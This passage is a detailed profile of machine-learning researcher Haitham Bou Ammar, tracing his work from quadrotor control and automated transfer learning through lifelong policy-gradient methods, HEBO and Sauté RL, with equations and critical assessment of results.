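# Haitham Bou Ammar: a career from lifelong reinforcement learning to Huawei Noah's Ark Lab London

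## Early work and the doctorate at Maastricht, to 2013

Haitham Bou Ammar is a machine-learning researcher working mainly on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that raise its total reward or lower its total cost. An undated profile on the robotics site Robohub, *Haitham Bou-Ammar*, lists him as leader of the reinforcement learning team at Huawei Technologies Research & Development UK and as an Honorary Lecturer at University College London (UCL). Much of his work addresses the problem that an agent learning every task from scratch needs more trials than are usually practical on a real machine.

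| Date | Post or degree | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Mobile Robotics Lab, University of Applied Sciences Ravensburg-Weingarten, Germany | Affiliation printed on a paper |
| 2012–2013 | Maastricht University, the Netherlands | Affiliation printed on papers |
| 13 June 2013 | Doctorate, Maastricht University | University record of the thesis |
| 2014 | University of Pennsylvania, United States | Affiliation printed on a paper |
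| Undated | Leader of the reinforcement learning team, Huawei Technologies Research & Development UK; Honorary Lecturer, UCL | Robohub profile |

### States, actions and policies

Researchers usually write a reinforcement learning problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P, a reward function R and a discount factor γ. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, and it depends only on the present state and action. R gives the reward for each step; some authors minimise a cost instead. The discount factor, which is at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

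A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent looks for the policy with the largest expected sum of discounted rewards. One way to find it is to use the Q-function. Q(s, a) is the expected sum of discounted rewards if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on, so an agent that knew Q would pick the action with the highest value. When the state is continuous, such as the angle of a pole, no table can hold all the values, and the agent has to fit an approximate function to samples. The Maastricht work repeatedly uses two algorithms that do this, least squares policy iteration (LSPI) and fitted Q-iteration (FQI).

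Policy gradient methods, which matter more for Bou Ammar's later research, adjust the policy directly. They give it numerical parameters θ and move these in the direction that raises the expected reward J(θ):

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) ]

Here τ is one complete run and R(τ) is its total reward. In practice, the agent tries its current policy many times, then shifts probability towards the actions it took in the runs with the highest total reward.

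Either way, the agent starts without knowing which actions are good, and it spends a large share of its early samples in states that teach it little. Matthew Taylor, who later co-supervised Bou Ammar, began from this problem in his dissertation, *Autonomous inter-task transfer in reinforcement learning domains*. He wrote that the basic algorithms are often slow in practice, and that transfer learning aims to speed up learning on a new "target" task by first training on a different but related "source" task.

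### Landing a quadrotor

Before the doctorate, Bou Ammar worked on flying robots, at first without machine learning. In *Nonlinear Tracking and Landing Controller for Quadrotor Aerial Robots*, Voos and Bou-Ammar (2010) addressed the short range of small drones, which can carry few batteries. They proposed landing the drone to recharge on a moving base station, either a ground robot or a ship. Both men listed the Mobile Robotics Lab at Ravensburg-Weingarten as their affiliation, which doesn't show whether Bou Ammar was a student or an employee there.

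A quadrotor is unstable without constant correction, and its equations of motion are nonlinear: how fast it starts to turn about one axis depends on the product of its rotation rates about the other two. Voos and Bou-Ammar handled this with two nested loops. The inner loop holds the craft at a commanded tilt. It computes the awkward product terms from the measured rotation rates and cancels them, a technique that control engineers call feedback linearisation. Each angle then obeys a simple linear equation. For the roll angle φ it is

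φ̈ = K·φ̇ + (L/I)·u, with u = w·(φ* − φ)

where φ* is the commanded angle, L the length of the rotor arm, I the moment of inertia, and K and w are constants that the designer tunes, K always negative. The outer loop controls velocity. It treats the inner loop as instantaneous, works out what acceleration would close the gap between the actual and the desired velocity, and solves the equations of motion backwards for the roll, pitch and total thrust that would produce it.

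For the landing they separated height from horizontal position. The height controller keeps the drone at a safe altitude, 5 metres in their example, until it is within about half a metre of the platform horizontally, and then brings it down. They tuned it so that the drone never overshoots, since an overshoot would mean hitting the deck. The horizontal controller borrows its geometry from missile guidance: it tracks the range to the platform and the angle of the line of sight. To show that it works, the two defined an overall error V, half the sum of the squares of the range, the angle and the two velocity mismatches, and chose the steering commands so that

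V̇ = −(Δvₓ)²/T₁ − (Δv_y)²/T₂

where Δv is the difference between the drone's velocity and the platform's, and T₁ and T₂ are response times. Voos and Bou-Ammar called this expression negative definite, which would mean that the error shrinks from every nearby starting point. Neither the range nor the angle appears in it, though, so it is zero whenever the velocities match, however far apart the two vehicles are. Taken alone it shows that the error cannot grow; showing that the gap actually closes takes a further argument.

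On a real prototype, the inner controller held a hover and recovered from disturbances to roll, pitch and yaw, though a misaligned sensor caused a small constant yaw error. The landing was tested only in simulation, where the drone caught up with and landed on a platform moving at half a metre per second. It also relied on the platform to measure and transmit its own position and velocity.

That design depends on a good model of the aircraft. In the same year, Bou-Ammar, Voos and Ertel (2010) used reinforcement learning instead in *Controller Design for Quadrotor UAVs using Reinforcement Learning*. They applied fitted value iteration, which repeatedly re-estimates from sampled transitions how good each state is, and obtained stable trajectories comparable to those of a feedback-linearisation controller. Learning saves some of the work of deriving equations by hand but requires samples, and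 the work at Maastricht was about reducing the number needed.

### The thesis and its question

Maastricht University awarded Bou Ammar the doctorate on 13 June 2013 for the thesis *Automated transfer in reinforcement learning*. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists Gerhard Weiss, Karl Tuyls and Taylor as his advisors. Weiss and Tuyls were at Maastricht, while Taylor was at Lafayette College in the United States and then at Washington State University.

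The question was how to automate transfer between tasks. When the source and target tasks have different states and actions, an agent can use experience from one in the other only after translating it through an inter-task mapping. In most earlier work, a person wrote this mapping by hand. A person can see that the angle of a hanging pendulum corresponds to the angle of a pole on a cart, but an independent agent lacks this insight. Some researchers had learned mappings automatically, either by supplying background knowledge about the variables or by testing candidate mappings one by one, though the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of variables.

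In *Automated Transfer for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, a journal article with nearly the same title as the thesis, Bou Ammar, Chen and colleagues divided the problem into three steps for a fully autonomous agent: choosing a relevant source task, learning how that task relates to the target, and transferring what it knows effectively. The papers Bou Ammar published with his supervisors around the time of the doctorate concentrate on the second step. They show that an agent can learn a useful mapping from raw experience, provided the pair of tasks is given.

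### Learning the mapping by sparse coding

*Reinforcement Learning Transfer Using a Sparse Coded Inter-task Mapping*, by Bou Ammar, Taylor and colleagues, outlined a first version of the method. *Reinforcement Learning Transfer via Sparse Coding* (Ammar, Tuyls and colleagues, 2012) gave the fuller account, which the group presented in Valencia at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. Its mapping, χ, takes a whole transition (a state, action and next state) in the source task and returns one in the target task. It can therefore capture similarities in how the two systems move, as well as between single variables.

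If someone supplied matching pairs of triplets, learning χ would be ordinary regression. Nobody has such pairs, so most of the method goes into making them. The tool is sparse coding, which describes each data point ζ as a weighted sum of basis vectors b, with as few non-zero weights a as possible. It minimises

Σᵢ ‖ζᵢ − Σⱼ aᵢⱼ bⱼ‖² / 2σ² + β Σᵢⱼ |aᵢⱼ|

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many weights, and a cap on the length of each basis vector stops the weights from shrinking artificially.

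1. The agent acts at random in both tasks and records triplets, 5,000 from the source and 2,500 from the target in the experiments.
2. The two kinds of triplet differ in length. A pendulum triplet has five numbers (angle and angular velocity, one action, then angle and angular velocity again), while the usual cart pole, which adds the position and velocity of the cart, has nine. The method sparse-codes the shorter triplets with as many basis vectors as the longer ones have entries, so that both now have the same length.
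3. A second round of sparse coding re-describes the source triplets in terms of 100 features, which can express combinations of variables that the designer of the task never listed.
4. The method describes the target triplets in terms of those same 100 features, again with as few non-zero weights as possible.
5. For each target triplet it finds the source triplet with the closest weights, by plain Euclidean distance, and traces both back to their original form. These are the missing pairs.
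6. A sparse Gaussian process, a regression technique that summarises the data by a small number of representative points to save computation, fits χ to the pairs.

The agent follows a good policy in the source task, uses χ to translate the resulting triplets, and gets the reward for each translated triplet from a simulator of the target task. LSPI or FQI then starts from these samples instead of random ones. The team named the two versions TrLSPI and TrFQI.

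Step 4 is the weak point. It compares the target's raw variables with the source's learned weights as if entries in the same position corresponded, but sparse coding produces its basis vectors in no particular order. The mathematics doesn't guarantee a sensible match, so the case for the method depends on the experiments.

### What transfer gained

The target task in both experiments was the cart pole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. One source task was the inverted pendulum, which is closely related. The other was the mountain car, in which a car has to get up a hill too steep for its engine. Ammar and colleagues counted how many steps the agent kept the pole up, and compared transferred samples with the same number of random ones.

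| Source task and algorithm | Measure | Transferred samples | Random samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, LSPI | Steps upright after 2,000 samples | 520 | 400 |
| Pendulum, LSPI | Minutes to an acceptable policy | 16, plus 3.7 to learn χ | 22.5 |
| Pendulum, FQI | Samples needed for 800 steps | 5,000 | about 10,000 |
| Mountain car, LSPI | Samples needed for about 600 steps | 2,000 | about 4,000 |
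| Mountain car, LSPI | Minutes to an acceptable policy | 17, plus 3.7 to learn χ | 22.5 |
| Mountain car, FQI | Samples needed for 800 steps | 5,000 | 9,000 |

Transfer roughly halved the number of samples needed in three of these comparisons, which is useful when each sample comes from a physical machine. It saved much less computing time. After subtracting the 3.7 minutes needed for the mapping, the saving was under three minutes out of 22.5 for the pendulum and under two minutes for the mountain car. These timings start only once the samples are ready, so they exclude the time spent learning the source task. Transfer sped up learning but did not improve the final policy. With 20,000 samples from the mountain car, TrLSPI and ordinary LSPI both reached about 1,300 steps.

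Oddly, at 2,000 samples the mountain car, which Ammar and colleagues described as very different from the cart pole, gave a higher score (600 steps) than the closely related pendulum (520). Perhaps the mapping captured a similarity in dynamics that a person would miss, or perhaps almost any orderly set of samples beats a random one. Comparing the mapping with a hand-written or deliberately scrambled one would help separate these explanations, but the experiments had only the random baseline.

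### When transfer hurts

The mapping ignores rewards, and Ammar and colleagues gave an example of how this could cause problems. In a task called "cart fall", which has the same cart and pole as the balancing task, the agent has to drop the pole as fast as possible. The physics is identical, so the method would match every transition to itself, and the two tasks would appear to be a perfect fit. But the best policies are opposites, so an agent that had learned to balance the pole would provide exactly the wrong examples. The new agent might then learn more slowly than it would have alone, an effect known as negative transfer. The team did not test this example. They expected that adding rewards to the distance in step 5 would prevent the problem, and left that for later.

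A second method from the same group has the same weakness. *Automatically Mapped Transfer between Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Three-Way Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (Bou Ammar, Mocanu and colleagues, 2013) replaced the chain of sparse-coding steps with a single neural network. One layer receives source triplets, another receives target triplets, and a hidden layer between them learns what the two have in common. Connecting all three layers directly takes computation that grows with the cube of their size, so the team split the connections into factors, which reduced the growth to the square. Because nobody knows which triplets belong together, the network could easily learn accidental pairings, so the team reshuffled the samples between training rounds. In transfer from pendulum to cart pole, LSPI converged in 9 iterations on 5,000 transferred samples, against 12 on random ones, and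 in 17 against 19 on 8,000. These gains are about as modest as before. When Decebal Mocanu presented the work at a conference, audience members asked how similar the domains really were and whether the problem needed a new three-way machine, according to a report of the session from TU Delft.

Bou Ammar and his co-authors conceded in the 2013 paper that fully autonomous transfer "is not yet possible", and they named a measure of similarity between tasks as an open problem. Without such a measure, a person still has to choose the source task, and the cart-fall example shows how much depends on that choice. Bou Ammar returned to the problem after moving to the University of Pennsylvania. There he, Eaton and colleagues set out to let the agent choose its own source task, in *An Automated Measure of MDP Similarity for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*.

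## Lifelong reinforcement learning at the University of Pennsylvania, to 2015

Bou Ammar went to the University of Pennsylvania in 2013 as a postdoctoral researcher in the group of Eric Eaton, who works on lifelong learning, in which a system learns many tasks one after another while keeping and improving the knowledge they share. Eaton (2025) dates the post to 2013–2015 in a curriculum vitae and gives its subject as lifelong reinforcement learning. The group's page at the university's robotics laboratory, GRASP Lab's *Lifelong Machine Learning*, gives 2013–2014. Two papers from 2015 list Pennsylvania as his affiliation, which fits the longer span better. Eaton advertised a similar post in September 2013, in *Postdoctoral Fellow in Lifelong Machine Learning at the University of Pennsylvania*, but the advertisement doesn't show who filled it.

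Eaton's grants paid for Bou Ammar's post. Taylor, who had co-supervised his work at Maastricht, was the principal investigator on one of the grants, from the Air Force Research Laboratory.

The problem had changed, though. A lifelong learner faces a long series of tasks in an order it doesn't control, rather than a single source and target picked by a person, and someone may test it on any earlier task at any time. It needs a store of knowledge that it can use and add to with every task.

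### ELLA, the supervised starting point

Eaton already had a method for building such a store in supervised learning, where a program learns from examples with known answers. *ELLA* (Ruvolo and Eaton, 2013) introduced the Efficient Lifelong Learning Algorithm, which keeps a shared basis, a matrix L whose columns are reusable components, and builds each task's model from a few of them. The usual alternative, batch multi-task learning, trains all the models together. ELLA took the tasks one at a time and came close to the same accuracy in less than a thousandth of the computing time.

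### How PG-ELLA works

Bou Ammar, Eaton and colleagues (2014), in *Online Multi-Task Learning for Policy Gradient Methods*, carried this over to reinforcement learning. They named the result PG-ELLA, after the policy gradient methods that it extends. The policy for task t has d numerical parameters, θ⁽ᵗ⁾, and the method assumes that

θ⁽ᵗ⁾ = L s⁽ᵗ⁾

L has d rows and k columns, and all tasks share it. The k coefficients in s⁽ᵗ⁾ belong to task t alone and set how much of each column goes into its policy. Over the T tasks seen so far, the aim is to minimise

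(1/T) Σₜ min over s⁽ᵗ⁾ of [ −J(θ⁽ᵗ⁾) + μ‖s⁽ᵗ⁾‖₁ ] + λ‖L‖²

J is the expected reward. The μ term is a sparsity penalty, as in sparse coding, so each task uses few columns of L and each column has to hold knowledge that other tasks can reuse. The λ term keeps L from growing too large.

Minimising this directly is too slow for an agent that keeps meeting new tasks. Calculating J requires all the trajectories (recorded runs) from every task, and evaluating each candidate L requires a new search for every task's coefficients.

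To avoid going back to the trajectories, Bou Ammar and colleagues approximated J. Suppose that α⁽ᵗ⁾ is the best set of parameters for task t when the agent learns it alone. Close to a peak, a smooth function looks like an upside-down parabola, so the loss from using Ls instead of α is roughly

‖α − Ls‖²_Γ = (α − Ls)ᵀ Γ (α − Ls)

where the matrix Γ holds the second derivatives and measures how sharply performance falls in each direction. This is a second-order Taylor expansion. The first-order term drops out because the slope at a peak is zero. Once the agent has α and Γ, it no longer needs the trajectories.

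The other saving is to leave the coefficients of old tasks alone. Each training session then has four steps:

1. The agent collects trajectories on the current task, with a random policy the first time and with the task's latest α on later visits.
2. It uses them for a policy gradient update, which gives α and Γ.
3. Holding L fixed, it finds the s that minimises ‖α − Ls‖²_Γ + μ‖s‖₁. This is a standard regression problem known as the Lasso.
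4. Holding every task's s fixed, it finds the L that minimises the average approximation error over all tasks so far, plus λ‖L‖². The answer comes from a set of linear equations, and the agent keeps running totals for these instead of summing over old tasks again.

The computation needed for a session doesn't grow with the number of tasks. Since every policy is built from L, step 4 can also improve the policy for an old task without further practice on it. Bou Ammar and colleagues showed that the change in L shrinks in proportion to 1/T, and that leaving old coefficients unchanged carries no penalty on average in the long run. Both results assume that the tasks are drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

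PG-ELLA also avoids the cart-fall problem of the Maastricht mappings, because it derives each task's coefficients, α, from that task's own rewards. Two tasks with the same physics but opposite aims would therefore get different coefficients.

However, the expansion assumes that α is a peak, and in practice the agent makes only one pass over its trajectories per session instead of waiting for the policy to settle. This shortcut weakens the argument because the slope at α is then generally not zero, and the term that the method drops may matter.

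### Tests on four simulated systems

Bou Ammar and colleagues made many versions of four machines, each version being a separate task.

| System | Goal | Tasks | What varied | Trajectories per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on a damped spring | Bring the mass to a set state | 30 | Spring constant, damping, mass | 50 |
| Cart pole | Keep the pole upright | 30 | Masses, pole length, damping | 50 |
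| Three-link inverted pendulum | Balance three joined rods on a cart | 30 | Masses, lengths, inertia, damping | 20 |
| Quadrotor | Keep the craft stable | 15 | Inertia about three axes, arm length | 50 |

Each trajectory lasted 150 time steps. After the lifelong training, the team started each task's policy at Ls and continued training it with episodic Natural Actor Critic (eNAC), a standard policy gradient method. For comparison, they ran eNAC on each task separately. On all four systems, PG-ELLA had a higher average reward than eNAC alone at both the start and the end, and its results improved as the share of tasks used to learn L rose from 10% to 100%.

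The comparison favoured PG-ELLA, which in the full condition had already practised every task at least once. The team partly addressed this on the benchmark systems by giving eNAC 50 extra trajectories at each iteration, which made no difference to eNAC's overall performance. Some of PG-ELLA's improvement with more tasks may also come simply from more tasks having a trained starting point, because the team set s to zero for any task not yet seen, which makes Ls zero whatever L contains.

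The shared basis can also be used without policy gradients. In a short student paper, *Online Multi-Task Gradient Temporal-Difference Learning*, Sreenivasan, Bou Ammar and Eaton (2014) used it for value functions, which estimate how good each state is. They trained on up to 50 versions of the mountain-car task and tested on 25 new ones, where the error was well below that of the same learner without transfer.

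### Sharing across different machines

PG-ELLA needs every task to have the same state and action variables, so a cart pole can't share its L with a helicopter. Bou Ammar, Eaton and colleagues, in *Autonomous Cross-Domain Knowledge Transfer in Lifelong Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, removed this limit in 2015 by adding one more matrix:

θ⁽ᵗ⁾ = Ψ L s⁽ᵗ⁾

All tasks on one kind of machine share a projection Ψ, which converts the general components in L into components of the right size for that machine. The agent learns the projections along with L and s. The sparse-coding method from Maastricht learned a separate mapping for each pair of tasks. Six kinds of machine make 15 pairs, but the new method needs only six projections for them.

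The experiment used six simulated systems, including a bicycle and a linearised model of a CH-47 helicopter, with three tasks each. Sharing across machines clearly outperformed PG-ELLA on the double cart pole and the helicopter, but matched it on the ordinary cart pole. In a harder test, the agent trained on the other five systems before the helicopter. It then learned faster than PG-ELLA and standard policy gradients, which had no prior training. The paper was a finalist for the distinguished paper award at IJCAI, a large artificial intelligence conference.

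### The safe lifelong learner

Step 4 of PG-ELLA can change every task's policy at once, and it has no safeguard against policies that are dangerous to the machine. Bou Ammar, Tutunov and Eaton set out to fix this in *Safe Policy Search for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Sublinear Regret* (2015). They also objected that PG-ELLA relies on good starting policies, since it approximates each task around a solution learned for that task alone.

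In this paper α stands for the policy parameters themselves, so α = Ls. Each task comes with linear limits on them:

Aα ≤ b

Each row of A and the matching entry of b set one limit, and the permitted region is where all these limits hold. Further limits keep the shared components in L from vanishing or growing without bound.

In each round the agent observes one task and updates in two stages. It first ignores the limits and improves L and the coefficients in turn, holding one fixed while it changes the other. If the result breaks a limit, the agent then projects it onto the nearest permitted point. The agent measures nearness with a Bregman divergence, a generalised distance that in the simplified form used here is a weighted squared distance. The projection also alternates between L and the coefficients, and each half is a convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve.

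A small example shows the projection with L held fixed. Let L have rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 1), and suppose that the unrestricted update gives s = (2, 1). Then

α = (1×2 + 0.5×1, 0×2 + 1×1) = (2.5, 1)

Suppose the limit is α₁ ≤ 2. In terms of the coefficients, this means s₁ + 0.5s₂ ≤ 2, and the present value is 2.5. The shortest way back to the boundary is at right angles to it, along the direction (1, 0.5). Moving by 0.4 times that direction gives

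s = (2 − 0.4, 1 − 0.2) = (1.6, 0.8), and so α = (2, 0.8)

The second parameter has changed too, although no limit applied to it. Cutting α₁ to 2 and leaving α₂ at 1 would need s = (1.5, 1), which is slightly further from the starting point (a distance of 0.5 rather than about 0.45). The full method in the paper also updates L, which shifts the policies of other tasks, so the projection has to satisfy the limits of every task seen so far.

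### The regret bound

Bou Ammar and colleagues measured long-run performance by regret, the learner's total loss minus the loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight, where a fixed choice is a single L and set of coefficients that satisfy all the limits. They proved that regret after R rounds is at most a constant times √R. The bound on average regret per round therefore shrinks as R grows, becoming ten times smaller between 100 rounds and 10,000. They described the regret of earlier lifelong methods such as PG-ELLA as proportional to R, in which case the average need not shrink. The new bound also holds for any order of tasks, even one chosen by an adversary.

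The proof, however, covers only a straight-line approximation of each task's loss, which the agent redraws every round around its latest permitted solution. If the loss were convex (bowl-shaped), low regret on these approximations would guarantee low regret on the real loss. But the policy depends on the product of L and s, and the paper acknowledges that the problem isn't convex in the two together, so the guarantee doesn't automatically carry over to the original learning problem.

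The theorem defines the loss as the negative log-probability of the actions in the observed trajectories and doesn't include the cost of those trajectories. A low loss means that the policy would probably repeat those actions, but it doesn't show that the policy would fly the quadrotor well.

### One observation against 545

The experiments used three simulated systems, a mass on a spring, a cart pole and a quadrotor, with 10 tasks for each. In each round, the agent observed one task through 50 trajectories of 150 steps. Training ranged from 150 rounds for the mass on a spring to 10,000 rounds, or 75 million simulated time steps, for the quadrotor.

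Without safety limits, the new method started better and learned faster than both PG-ELLA and standard policy gradients on all three systems. With safety limits on the quadrotor, it reached permitted parameters after one observation of a task, compared with 510 for PG-ELLA and 545 for standard policy gradients.

These figures are little help in judging how well the three methods learn. The new method is given the limits and projects onto them, so it should satisfy them after one update. The other two had no information about the limits, and the figures of 545 and 510 are how long they took to reach the permitted region without it. PG-ELLA with a simple projection added at the end of each session would have been a more informative comparison.

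"Safe" here also means only that the policy's parameters lie inside a region fixed in advance, and in these experiments the researchers generated the regions themselves. Bou Ammar and colleagues suggested that such limits could represent maximum torque, acceleration or position. This is plausible up to a point for torque. With the policies they used, the average command in a given state is a linear function of α, so one row of A can cap it. But the policy adds random noise to that average, so a single command may still exceed the cap. Position is harder to limit because it depends on the machine's dynamics as well as its policy, and someone would have to work out which parameters keep the machine within safe positions. Sauté RL, a later method from Bou Ammar's time at Huawei, instead tracks safety costs as the agent acts.

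These tests took place entirely in simulation, using a quadrotor model that other researchers had checked against physical aircraft. The paper cites Bou Ammar's 2010 landing work with Voos as one source for the model. The learner started from a conventional controller designed with a model of the quadrotor, so it did not have to learn stable flight from scratch.

### What came after

In PG-ELLA, the agent has to learn something about a new task without its existing knowledge before it can calculate s, even though that knowledge would be most useful at this stage. Eaton's group later set out to remove this limitation. In *Lifelong Policy Gradient Learning of Factored Policies for Faster Training Without Forgetting*, Mendez, Wang and Eaton (2020) kept θ = Ls, but their agent holds L fixed and applies the policy gradient directly to s, so it looks for a good combination of existing components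 from the first trial. It updates L only afterwards. They also restored the first-order term that PG-ELLA leaves out.

The new method learned faster than separate training on all six sets of simulated walking and running tasks, and finished with better policies on five. PG-ELLA finished below separate training on every set, and its performance on earlier tasks fell as it learned new ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Mendez and colleagues pointed out that the 2014 experiments had let the agent return to each task many times, which is easier than meeting each one only once. The 2014 gains thus seem to depend on repeated visits and fairly simple machines. The 2020 method requires someone to tell the agent which task it is facing, and the mix of tasks must not change over time.

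Researchers now often call the field continual reinforcement learning, and much of the recent work uses deep neural networks. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites work on knowledge transfer, training language models with human feedback, and plasticity loss, in which a network gradually becomes worse at learning anything new. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a gap between current systems and the field's goal, and the GRASP Lab page calls lifelong learning for intelligent systems "a largely unsolved problem".

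## From academic posts to leading a team at Huawei

After Pennsylvania, Bou Ammar worked at Princeton University and the company PROWLER.io before joining Huawei. The evidence is one paper that lists him at Princeton and another that lists him at PROWLER.io, neither of which gives his dates or position there.

### Princeton: sharing the work between processors

By August 2016, Bou Ammar was at Princeton's Department of Operations Research and Financial Engineering. That month, *An Exact Distributed Newton Method for Reinforcement Learning* (Tutunov, Bou Ammar and Jadbabaie, 2016) proposed a way to spread policy learning over many processors. His co-authors were at the University of Pennsylvania, and Rasul Tutunov later joined him at Huawei.

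Each processor i holds some of the recorded runs and has its own cost fᵢ. The processors have to agree on one set of policy parameters without sending everything to a central machine. If xᵢ is processor i's copy of the parameters, the problem is to minimise

Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ), subject to x₁ = x₂ = … = xₙ

In the simplest methods, each processor moves down the slope of its own objective function and averages its answer with its neighbours'. After t steps, the error is roughly proportional to 1/√t. With ADMM, a common alternative, it is proportional to 1/t. Newton's method also uses the objective's curvature to choose better steps, but each step requires solving a large set of linear equations that involves every processor.

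Tutunov and colleagues assigned weights to the disagreements between neighbouring processors and searched for the right weights. Since processors exchange information only with their neighbours, most of the coefficients in the resulting equations are zero. The team rearranged the equations into a series of simpler systems that the processors can solve by passing messages locally. Close to the solution, each step cuts the error by a larger factor than the previous step. On benchmark control tasks, the method was more accurate than ADMM.

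The proof requires every fᵢ to be convex, and the expected reward of a policy generally doesn't meet the equivalent condition. The guarantee can therefore apply only to a substitute, such as the paper's lower bound on reward, and only when the policy is simple enough for that bound to meet the condition.

### PROWLER.io: opponents of adjustable strength

By February 2018 Bou Ammar was at PROWLER.io, a British artificial intelligence company later renamed Secondmind. There he worked with Grau-Moya and Leibfried on *Balancing Two-Player Stochastic Games with Soft Q-Learning* (2018). People soon lose interest in a video game opponent they can't beat, so the three researchers wanted one whose strength a designer could adjust.

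Their starting point was soft Q-learning, which charges an agent for departing from a reference policy ρ. They used a reference that picks every action with equal probability. The best policy under this charge is

π(a | s) ∝ ρ(a | s) · exp(β · Q(s, a))

A larger β reduces the penalty for departures. Suppose an agent has two actions, worth 1 and 0 to the player. At β = 0 it chooses at random, at β = 1 it picks the better action about 73% of the time, and at β = 5 more than 99%. A negative β reverses the preference, so an opponent with β = −5 nearly always does what is worst for the player. Increasing β from negative to positive therefore changes the opponent from hostile to random to helpful.

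In the two-player version, each player has its own β and accounts for how the other is likely to act. Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that the game has the same value whichever player chooses its policy first. Each round of updates multiplies the gap between any two sets of estimated values by at most the discount factor γ, so every starting guess converges to the same values.

The player usually doesn't know the opponent's β, so it estimates the value that best explains the moves it has seen. It then sets its own β to the size of that estimate plus a margin Δ, the advantage the designer wants it to have. In simulated Pong, a player with β fixed at 50 easily beat an opponent with β = −20. When the player instead adjusted its β to match the opponent, its average reward fell to about zero, meaning the game was even.

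The opponents in these tests were programs built on the same formula. A person may play well in some situations and badly in others, and a single β can't represent that. The paper doesn't include tests against people, which would show how much this matters.

### Huawei and UCL

Bou Ammar moved to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company, between early 2018 and about the end of 2020. *HEBO* (Cowen-Rivers, Lyu et al., 2020) lists his affiliation as Huawei Noah's Ark Lab, the company's AI research lab, and also lists an honorary position at UCL. The later date is approximate because the paper first appeared in December 2020 but its text includes later revisions.

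He leads the reinforcement learning team at Huawei's London research centre. In an undated job advertisement, *Research Scientist*, Huawei lists the team's subjects as reinforcement learning, Bayesian optimisation, AI agents, language models, and models that combine vision and language. The applications include chemistry, physics, open mathematical problems and robotics. Huawei asks for people who can both publish at leading conferences and turn their ideas into working prototypes.

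*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) lists Bou Ammar's UCL post as Honorary Lecturer. Honorary titles at British universities are normally unpaid and go to people whose main job is elsewhere.

### HEBO: choosing settings with few trials

Bayesian optimisation addresses the same problem as Bou Ammar's work on transfer, a shortage of trials. It looks for the best input to a function that has no known formula and takes a lot of time or resources to evaluate. People often use it to choose a machine-learning model's hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as the number of units in a neural network. Each trial requires training the model again.

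The algorithm fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far. The model predicts a score for any untried setting and gives a measure of uncertainty. An acquisition function uses both to estimate how useful the setting would be to try. The algorithm tries the most promising setting, adds the result to its data and repeats.

The usual Gaussian process assumes that the random noise in the score is equally large at every setting and that the score varies in a similar way across the whole range of settings. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues examined both assumptions on 108 tuning tasks, built from nine kinds of machine-learning model, six datasets and two performance measures per dataset. To check the noise, they evaluated 50 settings ten times each in every task. The amount of noise differed significantly between settings in 72 tasks by one statistical test and 73 by another.

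HEBO, short for Heteroscedastic and Evolutionary Bayesian Optimisation, changes the standard method in four ways:

- It transforms the scores to even out the noise. For positive scores y it can use (y^ζ − 1)/ζ, with ζ fitted to the data, which becomes log y at ζ = 0. If the noise grows in proportion to the score, for example, taking logarithms makes it roughly constant.
- It stretches some parts of each setting's range and compresses others, using 1 − (1 − xᵃ)ᵇ with a and b fitted to the data.
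- It uses three acquisition functions together: the expected improvement, the probability of any improvement, and an optimistic estimate of the score. These often disagree, so an evolutionary algorithm searches for settings where no one of them can rise without another falling.
- It adds random noise to the acquisition values, to allow for errors in the statistical model.

Stretching the settings improved the model's fit in 106 of the 108 tasks. Transforming the scores improved it in only 70 and made it significantly worse in 25. Even so, when the team added and removed the parts one at a time, transforming the scores affected HEBO's final results the most, followed by the combined acquisition functions, the stretching, and the added noise.

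The low ranking of the noise isn't surprising, because Cowen-Rivers and colleagues' theorem gives little reason to expect it to help. They proved that the noisy acquisition function can come arbitrarily close to an average over many slightly different statistical models. But in their proof both the noise and the differences between models are very small, so the ordinary acquisition function is about as close to that average.

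HEBO placed first in the 2020 black-box optimisation challenge at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. According to *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Black Box Optimization Solvers* (2025), entrants' programs had to tune standard models on real data within a fixed number of trials, and the organisers hid the test problems. In the team's comparison on 108 tasks, each method had 16 rounds of eight trials. HEBO had the best average score on 74 tasks and improved on random search by about 8%. The challenge result is the stronger evidence, because the team couldn't design HEBO around the hidden problems. The 108 tasks use small datasets and simple models, and Cowen-Rivers and colleagues left deeper neural networks for later work.

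Others still build on HEBO. *tidyHEBO*, by Zhukov, Shaburova and Antonets (2026), fits the transformation of the scores and the Gaussian process together, whereas HEBO fits the transformation first. It ranked first among the methods they compared on the Olympus benchmark.

### Sauté RL: a budget for safety

The 2015 lifelong learner by Bou Ammar and colleagues restricted the parameters of a policy. At Huawei, the team instead limited the harm that builds up while the agent acts. The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process, in which each action has a safety cost l as well as a task cost c. The agent minimises its expected total task cost while keeping its expected total safety cost within a budget d:

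E[ Σₜ γₗᵗ · l(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Here γₗ is a discount factor for safety costs. The limit applies only to the average, so a robot could satisfy a limit of 20 even if it incurred a safety cost of 40 in half its runs and none in the other half. Sootla and colleagues wanted the limit to hold "almost surely", meaning with probability one.

Their method, Sauté RL, adds a safety state z to what the agent observes. It starts at the full budget and follows the rule

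zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − l(sₜ, aₜ)) / γₗ, with z₀ = d

Dividing by γₗ accounts for the discounting and keeps the rule the same at every step. In the experiments γₗ was 1, so z was the remaining budget. For instance, with a budget of 40 and safety costs of 10, 15 and 20, z goes from 40 to 30, 15 and then −5. Safety costs are never negative, so once z falls below zero it stays there. Keeping the total within d therefore means keeping z at zero or above at every step.

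The method then changes the task cost once the budget has run out:

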